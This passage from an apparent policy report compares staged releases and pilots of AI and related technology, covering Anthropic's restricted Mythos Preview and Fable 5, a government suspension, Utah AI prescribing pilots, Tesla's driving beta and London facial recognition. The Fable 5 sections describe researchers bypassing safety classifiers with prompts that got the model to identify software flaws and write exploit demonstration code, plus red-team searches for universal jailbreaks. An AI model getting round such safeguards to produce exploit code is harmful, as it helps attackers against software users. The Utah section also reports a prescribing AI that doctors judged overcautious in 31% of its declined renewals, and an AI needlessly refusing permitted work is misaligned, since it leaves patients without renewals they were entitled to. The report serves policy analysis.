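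Critics pointed out that Google had promised governments it would publish safety information about its important models. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card at general release. A six-page card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and two months before general release, and some critics found it too thin. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

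If Google's account is right, it tested the model before release and was late only in publishing, which is a much smaller fault than Microsoft's. But users and outside researchers had no way to check that account for three weeks. Google's defence also depended on the release being limited, which it was not in practice, because every user of a popular app could use the model for free.

### Project Glasswing

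Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because, in evaluations, it was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a model as capable. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's announcement of the programme, names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access.

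| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes early results and explains why it has not released the model to the public |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations; President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
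| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The second group of organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of these partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

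### Which evaluations came first?

When Anthropic announced the programme, it had already published a system card (a longer kind of model card) covering its evaluation methods, capability results and safety tests. Its security researchers had also published an account of how the model finds, reproduces and patches flaws, whereas the people who used Bing in India had nothing comparable to either document.

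These were the developer's own evaluations, but outside results soon supported them. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model, though the two versions may not have contained the same number of flaws.

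Mythos Preview was a restricted release of an evaluated model. Anthropic lacked a way to let the public use such a model without also helping criminals. In the May update, it said that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June it still described them as something it had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release" and launched Fable 5.

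The safeguards can't have appeared in a week, because Anthropic, the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them in the weeks before the launch. Most likely, the safeguards existed on 2 June and Anthropic had not yet decided that they were good enough. Anthropic did not explain what changed its mind in those seven days, and that explanation would belong in an exit report.

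Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each request, and those about hacking, biology or chemistry mostly go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic disclosed in its announcement that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during brief testing.

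Two months of Project Glasswing could have added little to that evidence. The partners were vetted security teams with permission to use the model for security work, so they had no reason to try to trick it. The preview showed how useful the model was to defenders, but general release depended on whether strangers could get past the classifiers. The increase in access was also very large. Access to Mythos Preview had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200, while Anthropic described Fable 5, three days after its launch, as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

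### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not Mythos Preview.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under US export controls, the rules that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using either model, including people inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models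 off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the prompts had elicited routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

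Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the models' return, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is surprising because no US law required anyone to approve the model before its release.

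News reports, including Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirm the suspension and the models' return. Almost all the technical details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. If its comparison with weaker models is right, the suspension removed very little danger. But officials could hardly have known on the first afternoon whether the Amazon technique was narrow or the start of something broader, and a short pause to find out would have been reasonable. The suspension lasted 18 days, and no published rule set out what would trigger or end it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

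US officials had early access to Fable 5 and helped test its safeguards, but the government still intervened three days after the launch.

### Executive Order 14409 and "trusted partners"

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order that set up a much gentler process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. Agencies were to design classified tests that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, with critical infrastructure in mind.

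Participation is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The 30 days come before the preview, not before general release. The order sets no length for the preview and does not specify what a developer must show before offering the model to everyone. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model for a week and still be within the framework. Unlike the FDA, which can block a drug trial, officials who dislike what they find cannot use the order to block the model and can only try to persuade the developer to wait.

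The Congressional Research Service identifies several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

#### A framework that nobody can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and the White House announced that they had done so. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is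 an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had seen the framework, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out.

The NSA has good reason to keep the questions in its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills worry the agency. Those risks don't justify secrecy about the rules on who counts as a trusted partner, how long a review takes or what happens when the government and a developer disagree.

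The missing rules matter because a place on the list has become valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained in October that membership still had no established criteria. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This seems an inexpensive improvement, because the research centres already have the secure buildings and staff.

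#### Who chooses the partners?

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House was now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Each company had previously chosen its own partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House said participation was voluntary.

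The public record is consistent with the two anonymous sources' account, which would be thin evidence alone. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved it on 26 June, and was still coordinating with officials over the remaining partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

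Both accounts may be accurate. A developer is free to ignore the framework, but after 12 June it knows that the government can use a different law to make a model unavailable within hours. Few companies would take that risk. The result is close to a permit system, but without the usual published criteria and right of appeal.

### Was Mythos Preview a test or a deployment?

Judged by the six questions, Mythos Preview was mostly a deployment to a small number of carefully chosen customers.

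The preview's main purpose was to let partners use the model, which they ran on their own code to find and fix real flaws. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also set a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. US rules limit charging for unapproved drugs, but no equivalent rules apply to AI previews.

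Anthropic learned from the programme. It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the model had flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Finding flaws was no longer the hard part, so Anthropic shifted support towards checking and patching them. The programme therefore passes the practical check of whether new data could change anyone's mind, at least about how to run it.

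The number of users grew fourfold in two months, but this was not scope creep, because Anthropic announced the expansion and set entry requirements. Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software and did not base the number of users on what was needed to answer a particular question. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

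Anthropic's announcements did not set an end date for the preview. In June, Anthropic offered every user an upgrade to Mythos 5, which is cheaper and about as strong or somewhat stronger. Partners could therefore move straight from the preview to its successor without having to stop and decide whether to continue.

The partners had agreed to take part. Most maintainers of the open-source projects had not, although anyone may inspect their code. The many people who depend on all this software had no say. Most of them probably benefited, but they would have borne much of the harm if a partner had misused the model or let outsiders gain access to it.

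Anthropic could withdraw access quickly because the model ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. But switching off the model would not have helped if details of unreported flaws had leaked. On 22 May, there were 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to maintainers.

Anthropic made stronger safeguards a condition for widening access, but it did not say in its announcements what result would end the preview. Outsiders could not tell in advance whether a breach at a partner or a stolen password would be enough.

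Judged by its purpose, Mythos Preview was in effect a deployment from its first day, as FDA expanded access often is. The "Preview" label did little harm in this case because Anthropic was open about what the partners were doing and had published its evaluations first.

### The argument over staged release

Developers justify staged release mainly as a way to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months of June, perhaps with no safeguards. Keeping the model entirely private would not have delayed those rivals, and releasing it to everyone in April would have given it to attackers at the same time as banks and hospitals. The patching figures support this argument. Only 75 of 530 reported flaws had been fixed by late May, so attackers with the same model would have had plenty of targets.

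Releasing a model in stages also gives the developer time. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Google made a similar case for its experimental label, arguing that feedback from early users can improve a model before businesses build on it. A developer can also reverse each stage, as long as it runs the model itself.

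Critics accept much of this but object to letting the company make the decisions. A developer chooses the partners, evaluates the model and decides when the next stage begins, while its rivals race to launch. The company may have judged carefully in the seven days between "yet to develop" and "robust enough", but nobody outside could review its judgement. Early access also favours large firms. Apple and Google had Mythos Preview two months before a regional water company could get it. Having the White House choose the partners does not solve this problem, and the secrecy of the framework makes it harder to detect.

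Britain also relies on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but cannot compel a company to share a model. They think its access to the newest models is under threat.

On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed official version of the critics' case. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which directly concern previews. Nobody has a statutory right to examine a model before release, developers need not provide safety evidence first, and no authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally before release, which even a careful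 system of previews does not cover.

The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. In June they differed over the Amazon report, and the US government used export controls to force action. This took the model offline, but it cut off every customer in order to exclude foreigners. According to Anthropic, the process began with a letter that gave no specific details of the concern. A law designed for such cases could have let officials demand a fix for one jailbreak while customers kept using the model.

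Anthropic largely agrees about the remedy. It wrote in its statement on the directive that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. Since then, it has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least how much it added to existing tools. But the company has committed only to starting "preliminary mitigations" at once for the most severe cases, and has not committed to withdrawing a model at any particular score.

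The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily regulate a preview given to 50 companies in the US.

Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer delay a later stage or suspend access, so all the evidence has to be gathered beforehand. The committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards before any irreversible release.

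## What happened in AI tests on patients, roads and streets?

A developer that runs its own chatbot can switch it off within hours. That may be too late for someone affected when AI prescribes a drug, steers a car or picks a face out of a crowd, so it matters who decides how far a test can go.

In Utah, companies need the state's agreement to move from one stage of an AI prescribing test to the next. Tesla expanded its test of driving software from about 2,000 drivers to about 400,000 without needing any such agreement. London's police tried live facial recognition ten times and then decided for themselves to use it routinely.

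### AI prescribing in Utah

In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside state rules for one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement, and for medicine that is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's FAQ, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether a rule should change.

Doctronic, a company with a popular health chatbot, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. The agreement lets its AI renew prescriptions written by a licensed clinician, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The original list of renewable drugs had 191 common ones, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

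A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment is working. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it must pass the patient to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets out what the state waives. The licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting software authorise prescription renewals, and makes a similar promise to doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Privacy law, federal law and the patient's right to sue stay in force. In its FAQ, the office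 describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise to named prescribers.

Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

#### Three stages of review

Each prescribing pilot starts with doctors approving every prescription and moves towards spot checks. The table compares Doctronic with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

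| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription first | Until 250 prescriptions in a drug group | First 250 renewals | First 100 patients |
| Condition for moving on | Agreed benchmarks and the office's approval | More than 98% agreement with doctors | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety exclusions |
| A doctor reviews decisions afterwards | Second phase | Next 1,000 renewals, with more than 99% agreement needed to move on | Up to the 500th patient |
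| A doctor checks a sample | Third phase | Monthly | Weekly |

Legion's figures come from PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Published accounts of Nolla differ on some details, and a patient can't easily tell which account is right. The state's FAQ describes approval by two independent doctors in the first stage and monthly sampling in the last, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one doctor and weekly sampling.

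Doctronic's pilot has grown slowly. Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The company could have grown much faster, since its proposal to the state mentioned tens of thousands of daily users.

The state also tightened the conditions during the test. Under the first version of the agreement, Doctronic could seek to leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 in each group of drugs before that group can advance. The change is sensible because 250 renewals, mostly of blood pressure tablets, would reveal little about how the AI handles antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

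#### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that a pilot in which a doctor reviews every renewal already meets the normal standard of care. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board was worried about what would come after it. The American College of Physicians has raised a similar concern, that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a patient's condition getting worse.

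The medical board can only advise, so it could not stop the pilot, but its letter had some effect. The board and the office now have a joint AI working group that reviews new proposals. Slides for a later meeting, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list outside checks on Doctronic's data and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. They also include a request for the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

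#### What the first results show

Results for Doctronic's first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew and sent the case to a doctor, the doctor thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time.

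Doctronic's AI would miss Legion's 98% threshold whether the state counts 91% or 97%, but it would pass Nolla's 95% threshold if the state counts 97%. A rule that requires a certain level of agreement therefore also has to specify what happens when two doctors disagree.

According to the state's slides, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because doctors disagree too. However, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about.

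Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be reasonable if the AI is too cautious, but doctors would then need to check the new version, because the 91% figure applies to the software before any adjustment.

The state had even less evidence about benefits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that nobody had told the office of a serious safety incident. Outside security testers had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. It had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages and at any hour, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. It is right to check safety first,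 but the state could have counted missed doses and waiting times from the beginning. If it starts only in phase two, it will have no earlier figures from the pilot to compare with.

#### Nolla's new prescriptions

Nolla Health began its one-year pilot on 5 October 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne upload photographs and answer questions about their health. The AI then picks each patient's treatment from a fixed set of creams and gels. It can't prescribe tablets, and it must block or refer patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne.

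The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients therefore pay to take part in a test, although the price is low and they can get acne cream without the app.

The size of the second stage is also unclear. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes it as covering about 500 further patients, which would end it at roughly the 600th patient. The difference is small. The third stage matters more because the published descriptions give no maximum number of patients for it. If the pilot gets that far, it could grow quickly while doctors check only a sample.

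Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live". The company says doctors had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Fadul hopes to lower the minimum age to 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Doctronic wants to add injectable drugs. Both companies clearly want to expand beyond their first pilot, but the state would have to agree first.

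The state has a kind of stopping rule for Nolla. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription. The office can also end any agreement at any time and for any reason.

Neither pilot has yet become a permanent deployment. A first term can last at most 12 months. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to a year, while the office's FAQ allows up to two, so a pilot could last two or three years. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the FAQ does not record an extension. Permanent use would need a change in state rules, which only the legislature or the licensing agency can make.

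Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might be a medical device under federal law, in which case it might have needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta

Tesla began its road test in October 2020 by sending software called Full Self-Driving Beta to a small group of customers. The software could steer, brake and turn on city streets, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Many of these customers had already paid thousands of dollars for a package that promised such features.

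Tesla needed no permit for this. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no federal standard covered this kind of software. California did regulate self-driving cars, but Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its system only assisted a human driver. The DMV accepted at the time that its permit rules did not apply.

| Date | Drivers with access, by Tesla's count | Who could join |
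|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | About 2,000 | Owners Tesla selected |
| January 2022 | Nearly 60,000 | Mostly buyers of the package with high driving scores |
| September 2022 | About 160,000 | Buyers with lower scores as well |
| January 2023 | About 400,000 | Any buyer in the US or Canada who asked |

The number of drivers in Tesla's test grew 200-fold in less than two years. Early on, Tesla removed some drivers who paid too little attention, and from autumn 2021 it used a score based on braking, cornering and following distance to decide who could join. But Tesla set the required score itself, later lowered it, and in November 2022 dropped the requirement in North America.

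Tesla's test produced an enormous amount of data, including video from the cars and records of drivers taking over, which the company used to improve the software. Tesla also published crash rates that looked much better than the US average. Those figures can't show that the software made driving safer, because Teslas are newer than the average car and the first testers had earned their places by driving carefully. A fairer comparison would have used similar drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with access to the software assigned at random. Tesla could have run this comparison, because for much of the test it had more customers waiting than places.

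#### The recall and later investigations

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA had found that cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software could drive straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop fully at a stop sign, enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It said it knew of no deaths or injuries linked to the problem.

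Tesla stopped giving the beta to new users until it had a fix, then sent the fix over the internet, so nobody had to return a car. The recall corrected particular faults, but it did not limit the number of drivers or require evidence before Tesla could start adding users again.

Calling the software "beta" made no difference to the recall, because NHTSA's powers cover defects in vehicles that people are driving. The recall gave the public some protection, but it came 28 months after the test began, when the software was already in hundreds of thousands of cars. By then the regulator had to identify a defect, whereas a company seeking a permit would have had to make its case first.

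Tesla dropped "Beta" in spring 2024 and renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", though the driver's job stayed the same. Version 12 had recently replaced much of the hand-written code for city driving with a neural network that learned from video, so the new system had a fairly short record on public roads when Tesla removed the test label. Tesla did not need outside approval for the new software or the new name.

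NHTSA has investigated the renamed product too. In October 2024 it opened an inquiry covering about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million vehicles, into traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. That inquiry started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These counts can't give a crash rate without the miles driven, but some of the reported behaviour resembles what the 2023 recall was supposed to correct.

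In December 2025 California's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features deceptively, partly through the phrase "Full Self-Driving". By the end of that year, Tesla counted about 1.1 million active customers for the software. Given its scale and purpose, the beta had probably become de facto deployment by January 2023 at the latest, more than a year before Tesla changed the label.

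#### California's separate permits

A company that wants to run cars without a human driver in California needs one DMV permit to test with a safety driver, then another to test with nobody at the wheel, and then a third to deploy. During testing, it must report crashes and can't charge the public for rides. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

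The authorities can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It did not suspend the permit for testing with a safety driver, so Cruise could have returned to that stage.

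Separate permits did not prevent the accident, and the regulators had expanded Cruise's service less than two months earlier. But the DMV was able to take the driverless cars off the road without first proving a defect in every car or negotiating a recall.

The permit rules depend on whether the car is designed to need a human driver, not on how many people the test exposes. A company with ten driverless cars needs a permit, while Tesla could put beta software in hundreds of thousands of cars without one. The reason is that an attentive driver can correct the software's mistakes. However, people find it hard to stay alert when a machine does nearly everything right. California requires training for the drivers in permitted tests, while Tesla's customers mostly had on-screen warnings and a system that checked whether they were paying attention.

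Tesla's own robotaxi plans do fall under the permit rules. At the end of 2025, the company still held only the DMV permit for testing with a safety driver.

### Live facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of the technology between August 2016 and February 2019, at places including the Notting Hill Carnival, a shopping centre in Stratford and the streets of Soho and Romford.

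No law specifically authorised or prohibited these trials. The police relied on their general powers to prevent crime and had to comply with human rights and data protection law. They did not need a licence or outside approval of a testing plan.

The trials were also police operations from the start. The watchlists contained real suspects, and officers stopped and arrested people. This made the tests more realistic, but people the software wrongly picked out faced real police stops.

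#### The Essex review

The police gave two University of Essex academics, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, access to the last six trials. The academics watched from control rooms and on the street, attended briefings and interviewed those involved. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* came out in July 2019.

Across the six trials, the software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible. They acted on the other 26, but four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped and checked the remaining 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

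Newspapers reported that the system was wrong 81% of the time, because only eight of the 42 matches were confirmed. That figure slightly overstates what the researchers knew, since nobody checked the identities of the 20 people whom officers rejected or lost. The system had misidentified 64% of the 22 people who were checked.

The police preferred a different figure, about one false alert for every 1,000 faces scanned. Both figures can be accurate because one is a share of the people scanned and the other is a share of the alerts. If cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten false alerts and five correct ones, the error rate is 0.1% of the people scanned but 67% of the alerts. The first rate matters to someone walking past and the second to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. The police figure makes the system look safe mainly because few of the people who pass a camera are on the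 watchlist.

The 16 rejected matches show that human review did some good. But officers accepted 14 wrong matches out of the 22 they were able to check, so review alone was a weak safeguard. Fussey and Murray also found that some watchlist entries were out of date, and that officers sometimes moved to stop a person before anyone had finished assessing the match.

The researchers' wider criticism was that the trial plans concentrated on whether the technology worked, and paid much less attention to whether it was more useful than ordinary policing or how it affected people's rights. Fussey and Murray thought a court might well find the deployments unlawful. They also objected to mixing research with live operations, partly because it made meaningful consent difficult. The police called the report negative and unbalanced, and pointed out that the trials had led to arrests.

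#### From trials to routine use

On 24 January 2020 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would start using facial recognition operationally. Its evaluation with the National Physical Laboratory had found that the system recognised about 70% of the volunteers and staff whom police had put on a test list and sent past the cameras.

The police made this decision openly, but they had also run the trials and judged the results themselves. In 2019, London's policing ethics panel had set out conditions for further use, but it could only advise.

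A legal test came that August in a case against another force, South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force after its cameras probably scanned him twice in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. In what it too described as a trial, the force had used the technology about 50 times between 2017 and 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

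The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three grounds. The force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law". Its data protection assessment was inadequate. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which was difficult to check because the manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data.

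However, the court did not ban live facial recognition, and forces could continue using it if they wrote clearer policies and checked for bias. The court also rejected Bridges' argument that scanning him had been disproportionate. South Wales Police later resumed using the technology. The ruling improved the rules for each deployment but did not require anyone to approve the move from a trial to routine policing.

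That move has led to far greater use. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police used the technology about 200 times, scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. It reported ten false alerts, or roughly one in 300,000 faces. Even allowing for changes in how the police set up the system, this is a large improvement on the trials, so the accuracy results from 2016 to 2019 are a poor guide to the current system. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. That is too few cases to measure bias precisely, but enough to justify further testing.

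In October 2025 the force began another pilot in Croydon, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of vans. Two months later the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition, almost six years after it became part of ordinary policing in London.

### Who had to agree to the next stage?

Utah and California both require an authority outside the company to approve a covered test before it moves to a more dangerous stage. The rule is useful even when the authority nearly always agrees, because the company has to produce evidence and someone has to sign the approval. It also creates a record of who made the decision and when, so the public can later ask whether it was sound.

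These permissions are not fully independent. Utah's AI office must both foster innovation and protect the public, and it negotiates each agreement with the company it will supervise. The medical board has less interest in a pilot's success, but it has no veto. Utah could let the board veto the move from phase one to phase two, when doctors stop checking prescriptions before patients get them. This would slow some pilots, but Doctronic has already spent at least seven months in phase one without the board having a veto.

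Tesla and the Metropolitan Police could each decide on the next stage alone. A safety regulator could order Tesla to carry out recalls afterwards, while the courts could check the police only if someone brought a case. Bridges won his appeal two years and eight months after the first scan he complained about, by which time London had already moved to routine use.

Whether a product needed permission also depended on its legal classification, which did not always reflect the number of people at risk. An AI that picks acne cream for 100 adults needed a signed agreement with two state bodies, but driving software that could run a red light did not, because the law treated the customer behind the wheel as the driver.

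## Did the people in these tests know and agree?

Drivers who used Tesla's beta had chosen to have it in their cars, but the pedestrians crossing in front of them hadn't agreed to be part of a test, and most of them probably didn't know one was under way.

Patients who take an unapproved drug through expanded access normally have to agree first. Consent in AI tests varies much more. Some people pick an experimental model from a menu, and others learn about the AI from a label on a message. Members of one Reddit forum didn't learn about the test until weeks after it ended.

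### What informed consent requires

To give informed consent, a person must receive the relevant information, understand it, choose freely and be able to leave later. eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* contains the FDA's detailed consent rules for medical research. Researchers must tell people that the study is research and explain its purpose, how long they will take part, the foreseeable risks, the possible benefits and the alternatives. They must use language the person understands, allow enough time to decide and keep pressure to a minimum. People must be able to refuse or leave without losing other benefits, and the consent form may not include a waiver of the right to sue for negligence.

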